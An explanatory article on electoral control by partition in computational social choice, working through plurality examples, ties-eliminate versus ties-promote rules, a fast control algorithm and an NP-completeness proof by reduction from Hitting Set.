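# Controlling elections by partitioning the voters or the candidates

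## Two-stage elections and the power to choose the groups

Computational social choice uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other methods of group decision. One of its oldest topics is electoral control, in which whoever runs an election tries to change the winner by changing the election's structure, without altering any ballots. The organiser might add or remove candidates or voters. Another method is to split the voters or the candidates into groups, hold a first round inside each group, and send the first-round winners to a final. Splitting is harder to object to than the other methods because all the voters and candidates still take part.

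A university department could hire one person by having its head divide the staff into two committees. Each committee picks a nominee from the full list of applicants, and the whole department then chooses between the two nominees. Everyone votes in both stages, but the head can sometimes determine who gets the job by choosing who sits on which committee.

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) set out the model that researchers still use. It appeared in a journal in 1992, and the survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) lists it among the three papers that founded the field. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) describes elections and control in essentially the same terms as the 1987 paper. The 1987 paper used the word "chairman", but later authors write "chair", which may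 be a person, a committee or a piece of software.

### Ballots and voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a collection of ballots. A ballot usually ranks all the candidates from best to worst without ties, so a > c > b means the voter likes a most and b least. A voting rule takes the ballots and returns one winner, several tied winners, or sometimes no winner.

Under plurality voting, the candidate ranked first on the most ballots wins. Under Condorcet voting, a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate in a pairwise contest, which compares two candidates by how many voters rank one above the other. Under approval voting, each voter instead marks every candidate Yes or No, and the candidate with the most Yes marks wins.

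Plurality and Condorcet voting can disagree badly. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

Candidate A has eight first places against seven for B and six for C, so A wins under plurality, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner.

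An election has at most one Condorcet winner and may have none. If three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

Most of the chair's power comes from how ballots are counted when a candidate is missing from a round. The remaining candidates keep their order on each ballot, so a voter with the ranking a > c > b counts as a supporter of c in any round without a.

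### The two rounds

In a voter partition, the chair splits the voters into two groups. Each group holds its own first-round election, called a subelection, over all the candidates. The winners advance to a final round, where all the voters choose among them under the same voting rule. The survey describes voter partition as a model of gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries for advantage. The resemblance is loose because elections by district normally have no final round in which everybody votes.

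In a candidate partition, the chair splits the candidates instead, and all the voters take part in every subelection. In one version, only one group of candidates goes through a subelection, and its winners face everyone in the other group in the final. In the other version, each group goes through its own subelection, and the winners of both meet in a run-off.

In constructive control, the chair tries to make a chosen candidate the sole winner. In destructive control, the chair tries to prevent a chosen candidate from being the sole winner. Bartholdi and his co-authors studied only constructive control; *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added destructive control. Under these definitions, if the chosen candidate ties for first place, a constructive chair has failed and a destructive chair has succeeded. Some later papers count a shared victory as a win, so a constructive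 chair needs only a tie for first place, while a destructive chair must keep the candidate from winning at all.

### Eight voters, three candidates

Hemaspaandra and her co-authors give a small plurality election in which a voter partition changes the result. Three voters rank the candidates a > c > b, two rank them b > a > c, and three rank them c > a > b. The chair wants c to win.

Without groups, a and c have three first places each and b has two, so a and c tie and the chair fails. Suppose instead that the chair puts the three supporters of c in one group with two supporters of a, and puts the remaining supporter of a in a second group with the two supporters of b.

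| Round | Who votes | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single election | All eight | 3 | 2 | 3 | a and c tie |
| Subelection, group 1 | Two a > c > b, three c > a > b | 2 | 0 | 3 | c goes forward |
| Subelection, group 2 | One a > c > b, two b > a > c | 1 | 2 | 0 | b goes forward |
| Final round | All eight | – | 2 | 6 | c wins |

Candidate a is not in the final, so the three supporters of a all vote for c, whom they prefer to b. This raises c's total from three votes to six.

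Candidate a is the strongest of the three in pairwise contests, beating c by five votes to three and b by six to two, and so would win a final against either. The chair therefore has to keep a out of the final, and does so by splitting a's supporters between the two groups so that a loses narrowly in both. Candidate b, the weakest of the three, helps the chair by beating a in one group and then losing to c in the final.

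Eight voters can be split into two groups in 128 ways, counting the one that leaves everyone together. If all candidates who tie for first in a subelection advance, only three of these splits make c the sole winner, and they differ only in which supporter of a goes to the smaller group.

Adding two voters, one with b > a > c and one with c > a > b, turns this into a case of destructive control. Candidate c now wins the single election, with four first places against three each for a and b. A chair who dislikes c can put the three supporters of a in one group with two supporters of c, and the three supporters of b in the other with the remaining two. Candidate c then loses both subelections by three to two, and a beats b in the final by seven to three.

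### What happens to ties

No ties occurred in those subelections. For subelections that do have ties, researchers use two rules to decide who advances. Under ties-eliminate (TE), only a sole winner of a subelection advances. Under ties-promote (TP), everyone tied for first advances. Condorcet voting needs neither rule, since it never has joint winners.

Another example from Hemaspaandra and her co-authors shows how much power TE can give a chair. Two voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > a > b, so four of the five voters put c last. The chair places c's one supporter alone in the first group and the other four voters in the second. Candidate c wins the first subelection. In the second, a and b tie at two votes each, and TE eliminates both, so c wins the final unopposed. Under TP, the same split would have sent a and b to the final as well, and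 c would have finished last with one vote to their two each.

Ties can also help a destructive chair. If one of the voters with b > a > c is removed, a becomes the plurality winner with two of the four votes. The chair can then form two groups, each with one supporter of a and one supporter of another candidate. Both groups tie, so nobody advances and the election has no winner, which is enough to stop a.

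In the eight-voter election, c wins in three of the 128 splits under TP and in 21 under TE. The number is higher under TE because the chair can also eliminate a by having a and b tie in the second group.

Bartholdi and his co-authors had used neither rule. For plurality, they required the chair to find a split in which every subelection had a single winner. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors thought it more natural to fix a tie rule in advance, and most later research has followed them.

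### What the chair knows and may do

The model assumes a powerful chair who knows every voter's complete ranking and knows that everyone will vote sincerely, that is, follow their real preferences in both rounds and not vote strategically in response to the grouping. The chair may also choose any split, including one that puts a single voter alone in a group.

Real organisers rarely have all this. Bartholdi and colleagues said their assumptions about knowledge and sincerity were "not intended to be realistic, but rather to be conservative". They wanted to prove that some elections are difficult to control, and such a proof is stronger if it holds even when the chair has every advantage. If finding a good split is hard for a chair who has read all the ballots, it will not be easier for a chair who knows less. Hemaspaandra and colleagues explain more exactly that full information is a special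 case of any model in which the chair may have more or less information, so a proof of hardness for the special case carries over to the general one.

This argument works in one direction only. A fast method for a chair who knows everything may be useless to a chair who has to guess, so a proof that control is easy can overstate the danger. The argument also does not extend to the assumption that the chair can choose any split. Requiring groups of equal size, for example, leaves the chair fewer options but creates a different problem, which could be easier or harder than the original. Some later researchers have found the unrestricted two-group model unrealistic because it gives the chair this free choice.

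Full knowledge of the votes is sometimes realistic, though. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors give the example of a computer science department where, after long discussions, most people know their colleagues' views. They also had in mind automated elections, such as combining the page rankings of several search engines, where the system's operator has all the ballots.

### From whether to how hard

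The idea of measuring an election's safety by computation came out of a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Under the theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from rankings, with at least three candidates able to win, either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Researchers call such misreporting "manipulation", as distinct from control, in which the chair acts and the ballots stay as they are.

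Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted the theorem and asked how hard it would be for a voter to work out a useful lie. They found that it was easy under plurality and several other common rules. The voter puts the favoured candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If at some point no candidate fits, no lie will work.

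They found one rule used in practice for which this method fails. Chess federations rank players by the games they have won, and break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each player has beaten. In elections, this rule is called second-order Copeland voting. Moving a candidate up a ballot can raise the scores of rivals who beat that candidate, so the voter cannot judge one place on the ballot without considering the others. The winner can still be computed quickly, but working out how to manipulate the result is NP-complete, a kind of computational difficulty explained in the next pages. The theorem still holds for this rule, since a useful lie sometimes exists, but the voter may be unable to find it in time.

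The paper on control asks the same question about the chair. It credits the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who suggested in 1984 that voting procedures be ranked by how difficult it is to profit from strategic behaviour. Until then, researchers usually counted the elections in which control was logically possible. The paper argues that this approach has a serious weakness, because any such count depends on an assumption about which elections are likely, and nobody could justify the assumptions in use. It offers computational difficulty as an addition to those counts, not a replacement for them.

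### Easy problems, hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. For an election, the size is roughly the number of candidates times the number of voters. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method always answers correctly, and these problems are conventionally considered easy.

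NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) compares such problems to jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku. The chair's question, "is there a split that makes c the sole winner?", belongs to NP under all three voting rules described above, because a computer can count the two subelections and the final for any given split in polynomial time.

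A chair with a large electorate cannot find the right split by trying them all. Eight voters allow 128 splits, fifty allow about 563 trillion, and a hundred allow more than 10^29. Whether a faster method exists depends on the voting rule and the tie rule.

The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, or equivalently that P and NP are different classes. The question is still open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains.

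To prove that a new problem is this hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast procedure that turns every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. The reduction must go in this direction so that a fast way to solve the new problem would also give a fast way to solve the old one.

Bartholdi and his co-authors illustrate this with a simpler form of control, in which the chair adds candidates to a plurality election. The known hard problem is Hitting Set, which is to decide whether a collection of items, no larger than a given limit, can include at least one item from every set in a list. Their example has five items, nine sets of three items each, and a limit of two. The only solution is the pair of items 2 and 5.

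The corresponding election has three candidates already standing, c, r and d, and five more whom the chair could add, one for each item. Initially r has 26 votes, c has 18 and d has 15. Nine of r's votes come from voters who represent the nine sets, and each of them stops voting for r once the chair adds a candidate for an item in that voter's set. Among the other voters, each added candidate takes another vote from r, one from c and none from d.

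Suppose the chair adds candidates 2 and 5. Then r loses all nine set voters and two others and drops to 15, c drops to 16, d stays at 15, and c wins. With any other pair, at least one set voter stays with r, who finishes on 16 or more, so c at best ties. With three added candidates c falls to 15, level with d. The chair can elect c only by solving the Hitting Set puzzle. (The printed example gives d 16 supporters, apparently a slip. The paper's general formula gives 15, and with 16 the chair's candidate would only tie.)

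Older texts, including the work of Bartholdi and his co-authors, often make the stronger claim that NP-complete problems appear to require exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies by some fixed factor with each step up in size. The exponential time hypothesis is the claim that no method can solve every case of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical conditions, in less than exponential time. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed that OpenAI's algorithm runs fast enough to refute it. The algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so the result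 does not change the line between P and the NP-complete problems or the definitions that rest on it.

### Immune, vulnerable, resistant

With these tools, one can classify voting rules by how well they resist a given kind of control. A rule is immune if the chair can never use that kind of control to change the result in the desired way. For instance, Condorcet voting is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because if c does not already beat every rival in pairwise contests, adding more rivals cannot make c the winner.

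A rule is vulnerable if control sometimes works and a polynomial-time algorithm can determine when. This helps a chair who wants to control the election, especially since in most known examples the same algorithm also finds a split that works. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors call a rule with this further property certifiably vulnerable.

A voting rule is resistant to a type of control if that control sometimes works but deciding whether it can work in a given election is NP-complete. Some papers, including the 2025 survey, require only that the problem be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP but not necessarily in NP. The two definitions agree for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting, because a proposed split can always be checked quickly. Resistance is a weaker protection than immunity because successful splits still exist. NP-completeness also concerns the worst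 cases, so it does not show how hard an ordinary election would be to control.

A voting rule's label, such as vulnerable or resistant, depends on the type of control, the aim and, where ties can arise, the tie rule. For example, plurality voting under voter partition is vulnerable with ties-eliminate and resistant with ties-promote, whether the aim is constructive or destructive.

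## Plurality voting when ties eliminate: a fast method for finding the split

Under plurality voting with ties-eliminate, a chair can quickly find a split that works or show that none exists. In the first round, each ballot counts for its first choice, whichever group the voter is in. Bartholdi and colleagues explain that this reduces the problem to counting, because one voter's effect does not depend on where the chair puts the others. The chair only has to decide how many supporters of each candidate go into each group. Lower preferences matter only in the final, which has at most two candidates because each group sends at most one.

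Take an election with 34 voters, in which the chair wants c to win:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 14 | a > c > d > e |
| 10 | c > a > d > e |
| 7 | d > a > c > e |
| 3 | e > c > a > d |

Candidate a leads with 14 first choices to c's 10 and would also beat c in a pairwise contest by 21 votes to 13. The chair therefore has to keep a out of the final.

Voters with the same ranking are interchangeable, so only 2,640 of the roughly 8.6 billion possible splits are distinct, and a computer could try all of those. Trying every distinct split does not work in general, because each additional candidate with k supporters multiplies their number by k + 1.

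### The original method, without ties

If ties are forbidden, as Bartholdi and his co-authors required, c can win overall only by winning one group and then beating the other group's winner, d, in the final. Let score(x) be the number of voters who rank x first.

The chair can safely put all of c's supporters in the first group and all of d's in the second. Moving a supporter of c from the second group to the first gives c a vote where c needs it and takes a vote away from one of d's rivals. The same reasoning applies to d's supporters.

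The chair must then place everyone else so that no third candidate x catches up with c or d. The first group can hold at most score(c) − 1 supporters of x, and the second at most score(d) − 1. All of x's supporters have to go somewhere, so the split is possible only if

score(x) ≤ score(c) + score(d) − 2

for every other candidate x. If they all meet this limit, the chair puts up to score(c) − 1 supporters of each into the first group and the rest into the second.

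The limit rises with d's support, so the chair needs to test only the candidate with the most support among those whom c beats in a pairwise contest. Finding that candidate requires comparing c with each rival on every ballot, so the work is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of voters.

In the 34-voter election, c beats d by 27 to 7 and e by 31 to 3. Candidate d has more first choices than e, so the limit is 10 + 7 − 2 = 15. Candidate a has 14 supporters, which is within the limit, so control is possible. The chair puts c's ten supporters, nine of a's and all three of e's in the first group, and d's seven supporters and a's other five in the second. Candidate c wins the first group by one vote, d wins the second by seven to five, and c wins the final.

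The 1992 proof uses a misleading shorthand for the pairwise condition, saying that c can beat any candidate who has fewer first choices than c. In the 21-voter election from the Stanford Encyclopedia, candidate C has six first choices and A has eight, but C beats A by 13 to 8. A chair who favours C can put C's six supporters in their own group. A then wins the other group with eight votes to B's seven, and C wins the final. Someone using the shorthand would think that C could beat only D, who has no first choices, and would wrongly conclude that control was impossible. The shorthand would also lead a chair who favours B to set up a final against C, which B loses by 11 to 10. The proof's estimate of the running time allows for a separate election against each rival, so the shorthand evidently stands for real pairwise contests.

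### Using a tie to empty the second group

Hemaspaandra and colleagues extended the method to ties-eliminate. *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers suggested this tie rule is more natural when the goal is a sole winner, and that ties-promote suits a chair who would accept a shared victory.

The extended method has five cases, and in all of them c must be the sole winner of one group. Three cases need no search: the other group is empty, c wins it alone, or c ties for first in it. In these cases no rival finishes ahead of c in either group, so c has more first choices overall than anyone else. c therefore already wins the single election, and the chair can leave all the voters together.

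In the fourth case, an opponent whom c beats in a pairwise contest wins the second group. The limit is the same as before, and the algorithm tests each possible opponent in turn.

In the fifth case, which was impossible under the 1992 rules, two rivals tie for first in the second group. The ties-eliminate rule removes both, so c wins the final unopposed and no longer has to beat anyone in a pairwise contest.

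Let d now be the tied candidate with fewer first choices overall. The tie cannot be at a higher number of votes than score(d), so the second group can hold at most score(d) supporters of any rival. This is one more than before, because other candidates may now draw level with d. The first group can still hold at most score(c) − 1. The condition is therefore

score(x) ≤ score(c) + score(d) − 1

for every rival x, including the other candidate in the tie. If it holds, the chair puts all of c's supporters in the first group and all of d's in the second, then adds an equal number of the other tied candidate's supporters to the second group. The rest of that candidate's supporters go to the first group, and everyone else fills the remaining room. In both the fourth and fifth cases, c needs at least one first choice, since nobody can win a group without one.

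In the 34-voter election, adding more voters with a's ranking shows where each case stops working:

| Supporters of a | First group | Second group | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 c, 9 a, 3 e: c goes forward | 7 d, 5 a: d goes forward | c beats d |
| 16 | 10 c, 9 a, 3 e: c goes forward | 7 d, 7 a: nobody goes forward | c is unopposed |
| 17 | No split works | No split works | c cannot win |

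With 16 supporters, a is over the limit of 15 for a final against d, but the tie still eliminates a. With 17, the first group has room for nine of them and the second for seven, which leaves one over. If the extra voter joins the first group, a ties with c, which eliminates c. If the extra voter joins the second, a wins that group and then beats c in the final by 24 to 13.

The algorithm has few possibilities to check. With four candidates, c has three possible opponents and there are three possible tied pairs. With a hundred candidates, these numbers rise to 99 and 4,851, and each check needs only vote totals and simple arithmetic. This approach does not work under ties-promote, because any number of candidates may reach the final.

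Plurality is certifiably vulnerable here because the algorithm also produces the split. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, point out that someone like a campaign manager wants the successful action itself, and that a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question does not always come with a fast way to find a solution. For example, if no polynomial-time method can factor large whole numbers, then some problems have a fast method for the first task but not the second.

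Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, found that constructive control of plurality under ties-eliminate remains solvable in polynomial time for two equal-sized groups or any fixed number of groups.

### A simpler test, and what the chair must know

When c has at least two rivals, the two limits lead to a simpler test. The best pair to tie is the two rivals with the most first choices, because this makes score(d) as large as possible. The tie then works exactly when the gap between those two rivals is smaller than score(c). If an opponent other than the leading rival meets the fourth case's limit, the gap is always small enough for the tie to work as well. The fourth case is therefore needed only when c can beat the leading rival.

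A chair can thus make c win if c has at least one first choice and either beats the leading rival in a pairwise contest or has more first choices than the gap between the top two rivals. Otherwise control is impossible. In the 34-voter election, a beats c, so control depends on whether c's ten first choices exceed the gap between a and d. The gap is seven votes at first and nine when a has 16 supporters, so control is possible in both cases. When a has 17 supporters, the gap is ten and control is impossible.

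It follows that a chair can always elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival, if at least one voter ranks that candidate first. The chair puts those voters in one group, which the Condorcet winner wins, and everybody else in the other. If one rival wins the second group, the Condorcet winner beats that rival in the final. If the second group ties, the tied candidates are eliminated and the Condorcet winner is unopposed.

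The test also requires much less information than the model assumes the chair has. The chair needs to know only each voter's first choice and whether c would beat the leading rival, but the first choices must be accurate. In the original 34-voter election, c and d together have 17 supporters to a's 14, so their winning margins over a in the two groups can total at most three votes. If both are to win their groups, one of them must therefore win by a single vote. If one supposed supporter of c in the first group votes for a instead, a wins that group by ten to nine and goes on to beat d in the final.

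### Blocking a candidate

Now let c be the candidate the chair wants to stop. If c is not the sole winner of the single election, the chair can again leave everyone together. If c is the sole winner and has only one rival, control is impossible, because c will win at least one group and then the final.

With two or more rivals, the algorithm of Hemaspaandra and her co-authors first looks for a way to keep c out of the final. This is possible if two rivals, d and e, satisfy

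score(c) ≤ score(d) + score(e).

The chair puts d's supporters in one group and e's in the other, then divides c's supporters so that they don't outnumber the rival's supporters in either group. Since a tie eliminates c, neither rival needs a lead, so nothing is subtracted from their combined total. The condition is also necessary. If c wins neither group, then in each group some rival gets at least as many votes as c. The two rivals must be different, because a single rival who did this in both groups would have at least as many first choices as c overall, and c would not be the sole winner.

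If no two rivals have enough support between them, c will win at least one group whatever the chair does, so the chair can only stop c in the final. The chair needs an opponent d who wins the other group and at least ties with c in a pairwise contest. The published algorithm again requires every other candidate x to satisfy score(x) ≤ score(c) + score(d) − 2. But here c has more first choices than d and x combined, so the condition always holds if d has at least one first choice. The chair can put d's supporters in a group by themselves.

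Suppose c has five supporters, four rivals have two each, and all eight of the rivals' supporters rank c last. Any two rivals together have only four votes, fewer than c's five. But if the chair puts one rival's two supporters in a group of their own, that rival reaches the final and beats c by eight votes to five.

In the original 34-voter election, a chair could use the first method against a, who wins the single election and would beat every other candidate in a pairwise contest. The chair puts ten of a's supporters in a group with the ten supporters of c, and a's other four supporters in a group with the seven supporters of d and the three of e. Candidates a and c tie in the first group and are both eliminated. Candidate d wins the second group and then the final unopposed, even though 27 of the 34 voters prefer a to d.

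If a has 17 supporters, the chair cannot elect c but can stop a from winning by making a tie with c at ten votes each in one group and with d at seven votes each in the other. No candidate then reaches the final, so the election has no winner. If a has 18 supporters, the chair can no longer stop a.

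## Plurality voting when ties promote: why the same problem becomes NP-complete

Suppose the 36-voter version of the last election, in which a has 16 supporters, uses ties-promote instead of ties-eliminate. Under the chair's split, c wins the first group, and a and d tie at seven votes each in the second. TE eliminated a and d, but TP sends both to the final with c. Candidate e is not in the final, so e's three supporters vote for c, and a wins with 16 votes to 13 for c and 7 for d.

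No other split makes c win. Candidate a beats c in every final that includes them both, so the chair would have to make a lose outright in each group. For that to happen, a can have at most nine votes against c's ten in one group and at most six against d's seven in the other, which accounts for only 15 of a's 16 supporters.

Under TP, the chair loses power in this election but gains it in others, because tied candidates now reach the final. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that TP makes plurality resistant to voter partition, whether the chair wants to elect a candidate or block one.

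### Choosing the finalists

Under TP, a chair can put one supporter of each of several candidates into a small group. These candidates tie with one vote each, and all of them advance. Everyone else votes in the other group, whose winner also advances. The chair can therefore send almost any set of candidates to the final, as long as each is at least one voter's first choice.

The choice of finalists matters because each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues used this to explain why plurality resists control by adding or deleting candidates. The effect of adding one candidate depends on which others are standing. Under TP, a chair who partitions only the voters also determines which candidates reach the final, so the same difficulty arises.

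With 100 candidates, TE allows at most 5,051 different finals, because no more than two candidates can advance. Under TP, more than 10^30 different sets of candidates might advance. The chair can still check any one of these sets quickly, because once the chair has fixed which candidates should win each group and with how many votes, each candidate's supporters can be divided without regard to anyone else's. The difficulty comes from the number of possible finals, so it arises only when there are many candidates. With five or six, a computer can try them all.

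A large number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard, however. The 34 voters could also be split in billions of ways under TE, but comparing a few vote totals made it unnecessary to search them. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors used a reduction from Hitting Set to show that no such shortcut is likely under TP.

### Turning a puzzle into an election

The task in Hitting Set is to choose at most k of m items, b1 to bm, so that each of n given sets contains at least one chosen item. For example, with six items, the sets {b1, b2} and {b2, b3}, and k = 1, the only solution is to choose b2. Items b4, b5 and b6 belong to neither set, but they will matter later.

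The election has one candidate for each item and two more, c and w. Its voters are as follows:

| Ranking begins with | Voters in general | Voters in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c > w | 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 | 22 |
| w > c | 2n(k + 1) + 5 | 13 |
| The items of one set, then c | 2(k + 1) for each set | 4 for each of two sets |
| One item, then w | 2 for each item | 2 for each of six items |

The remaining preferences and the items within a set can be in any order, so let four voters in the example have b1 > b2 > c and four have b2 > b3 > c. There are 55 voters in total. Candidate c wins the single election with 22 votes, against 13 for w and six each for b1 and b2. The chair wants w to win.

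If no item from a set reaches the final, that set's four voters turn to c. But each item that reaches the final keeps two voters who would otherwise turn to w. The chair therefore needs to promote a small collection of items that includes at least one from every set, and finding such a collection is the original puzzle.

To promote b2, the chair puts one supporter of w and one of b2's own two voters in a group by themselves. They tie at one vote each, so both candidates advance. Candidate c wins the other group, which has 53 voters. Other choices of items work in the same way, with these results in the final:

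| Items promoted with w | c | w | Promoted items | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | – | c |
| b1 | 26 | 23 | 6 | c |
| b2 | 22 | 23 | 10 | w |
| b1 and b2 | 22 | 21 | 6 each | c |

With b2 in the final, all eight set voters support b2 because it belongs to both sets. Its own two voters bring its total to ten. Candidate c stays at 22. The two voters for each of the other five items move to w, who rises from 13 to 23 and beats c by one vote.

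If the chair promotes b1 instead, w again has 23 votes, but c has 26, because the four voters with b2 > b3 > c find neither b2 nor b3 in the final and vote for c. Promoting both b1 and b2 keeps c at 22, but only four items are then missing from the final, so w gains eight votes instead of ten and has 21. Of the 64 possible collections of items to promote, only the one containing just b2 makes w win.

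### Why the election always matches the puzzle

Suppose w, c and r of the items reach the final, and that these items miss s of the sets. Adding up the votes gives

w's lead over c = 1 + 2(k − r) − 2(k + 1)s.

If exactly k items are promoted and they solve the puzzle, w wins by one vote. A solution with fewer than k items can always be extended to k by adding other items.

Suppose instead that c reaches the final but doesn't win it alone. Every item has fewer votes than c, so only w can prevent c from winning alone. If w is absent, w's supporters turn to c, who wins. So w must be in the final and must at least tie with c. The lead is always an odd number, so they can't tie, and w must be ahead. If the promoted items missed even one set, w would lose 2(k + 1) votes and could recover at most 2k of them by having fewer items in the final. The promoted items must therefore hit every set, and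 there can be at most k of them, so they solve the puzzle.

This argument fails if the chair can keep c out of the final. Suppose a puzzle has three items, the sets {b1} and {b2, b3}, and a limit of one. It has no solution, since no item belongs to both sets. The construction gives c 16 first choices, w 13 and b1 six. The chair can put b1's six supporters in one group with four of c's, and everyone else in the other group, where w beats c by 13 to 12. Candidates w and b1 advance, and w easily wins the final. The chair succeeds even though the puzzle has no solution, so the election gives the wrong answer to the puzzle.

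Hemaspaandra and her co-authors therefore use only puzzles that satisfy

n(k + 1) + 1 ≤ m − k.

This requires many items compared with the number of sets. Each additional item gives c two more first choices and w none, so with enough items c becomes too strong to lose in both groups. As when blocking a candidate under TE, the chair needs a different rival to beat c in each group. To beat c outright in both, the two rivals together must have at least two more first choices than c. Under the restriction, w and the strongest item together have at most one more than c. The 55-voter election includes items b4, b5 and b6 for this reason. In that election, w has 13 first choices and no item can have more than ten, however the set voters order their items, so the two rivals have at most 23 together, and the chair would need 24.

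The restricted problem is still NP-complete. The proof takes any ordinary puzzle with k smaller than the number of items and adds to each set k + 1 new items that belong to no other set. The larger puzzle always satisfies the inequality. It also has the same answer as the original, because a new item hits only one set, and any original item in that set would hit that set too.

Under the restriction, c always wins or ties for first in one group, and so reaches the final. This makes three statements equivalent: the puzzle has a solution, the chair can make w the sole winner, and the chair can stop c from being the sole winner. The same construction therefore proves resistance to both constructive and destructive control, and Hemaspaandra and her co-authors reuse it for the case where the chair splits the candidates.

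The election is also quick to write down. It has 4m − 2k + 6n(k + 1) + 9 voters, a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The nine-set puzzle from the first section, with 25 idle items added to satisfy the restriction, becomes an election with 287 voters. A polynomial-time method for choosing the groups would therefore solve every Hitting Set puzzle in polynomial time.

### Harder to control, or just more ways to do it?

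The labels "resistant" and "vulnerable" can mislead about which rule is safer in a particular election, as the 55-voter example shows. Under TE, the chair cannot stop c from winning it. Candidate c has 22 first choices and no two rivals together have more than 19, so c always wins at least one group. At most one opponent can join c in the final, and c beats every rival head-to-head, including w by 30 to 25.

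The same holds for every election the construction produces, provided the puzzle has at least one more item than the restriction requires. Under TE, no partition of these elections achieves the chair's goal. They are hard to control under TP only because TP makes control possible.

The elections used so far show all the combinations that matter:

| Election and goal | TE | TP |
|---|---|---|
| 34 voters, elect c | Possible | Possible with the same split |
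| 36 voters, elect c | Possible | Impossible |
| 55 voters, elect w | Impossible | Possible |

The split in the 34-voter election works under both rules because neither group has a tie. A chair under TP can therefore start with the fast method from 1992, which looks for splits without ties. If it finds one, the chair has no hard problem to solve, so NP-completeness can protect an election only if the chair needs a tie.

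### Relying on a clause about ties

Under voter partition, plurality goes from vulnerable to resistant when ties promote. Bartholdi and colleagues had set tie-breaking aside, thinking this made their results more general because they would hold under any tie-breaking scheme, which was too optimistic for voter partition. Hemaspaandra and colleagues concluded that tie-breaking is "far from a minor issue", and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* credits them with showing that the choice of tie rule can change the complexity of control.

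Legislators probably did not consider computational complexity when they wrote clauses that promote tied candidates. California's primaries send the top two candidates to the general election, and state law, as quoted by the Los Gatan, also advances everyone who ties for second place. This clause applied in a March 2024 primary for the US House of Representatives. CalMatters (2024) reported that Evan Low and Joe Simitian each had 30,249 votes, so both were due to join the leader, Sam Liccardo, on the November ballot. The primary did not divide voters into groups, so it was not a voter partition, but its rule for second place worked like ties-promote.

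*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) describes an Alabama statute that has the sheriff draw lots when the top two candidates for a county or precinct office tie, but gives no procedure for a three-way tie.

Such gaps seldom matter in large elections. Xia found that if voters choose their rankings at random, the probability of a k-way tie for first place under plurality falls in proportion to n^(−(k − 1)/2), where n is the number of voters. With a hundred times as many voters, two-way ties become about ten times rarer and three-way ties about a hundred times rarer. Random rankings are unrealistic, and in Xia's more general model, where voters can favour particular candidates, ties can become exponentially rare.

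These probabilities describe ties that nobody arranged, but the chair in the proof creates one deliberately in a group of only k + 1 voters. The chair has to predict only those ballots correctly, however large the whole electorate is. An obvious remedy is to ban tiny groups. Erdélyi and colleagues object that the standard model would let someone divide a state of 100 million people into one district of three voters and another containing everybody else. But they also proved that plurality under TP remains NP-complete when the two groups must be the same size, so the hardness does not depend on tiny groups.

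A deliberate tie is still easily broken. In the 55-voter election, if the supporter of b2 in the small group doesn't vote in the first round, only w advances from that group, and w loses the final to c by 30 to 25. In larger groups, the count may also be too inaccurate to preserve a tie. Garofoli (2024) reported that a recount of the California primary put Low five votes ahead of Simitian, and only Low and Liccardo advanced.

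A chair who cannot rely on exact ties will want comfortable margins instead, and splits with comfortable margins are easy to find. Suppose c and an opponent d, whom c beats in a pairwise contest, must each win their group by at least t votes. Each then needs at least t first choices, and every other candidate x must satisfy

score(x) ≤ score(c) + score(d) − 2t.

With t = 1, this is the 1992 condition. The chair can control fewer elections when t is larger, but the test takes no longer. It works the same way under TE and TP because the split contains no ties.

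## Approval and Condorcet voting: hard to pick the winner, easy to block one

Under plurality, a first-round ballot adds one vote to one candidate's total, so the chair can plan a split by counting votes. An approval ballot may add a vote to the totals of half the candidates. Under Condorcet voting, a ranking of ten candidates counts in 45 pairwise contests, and c must win all nine of its own to win a group. Moving a voter into c's group may help c against some rivals and hurt c against others.

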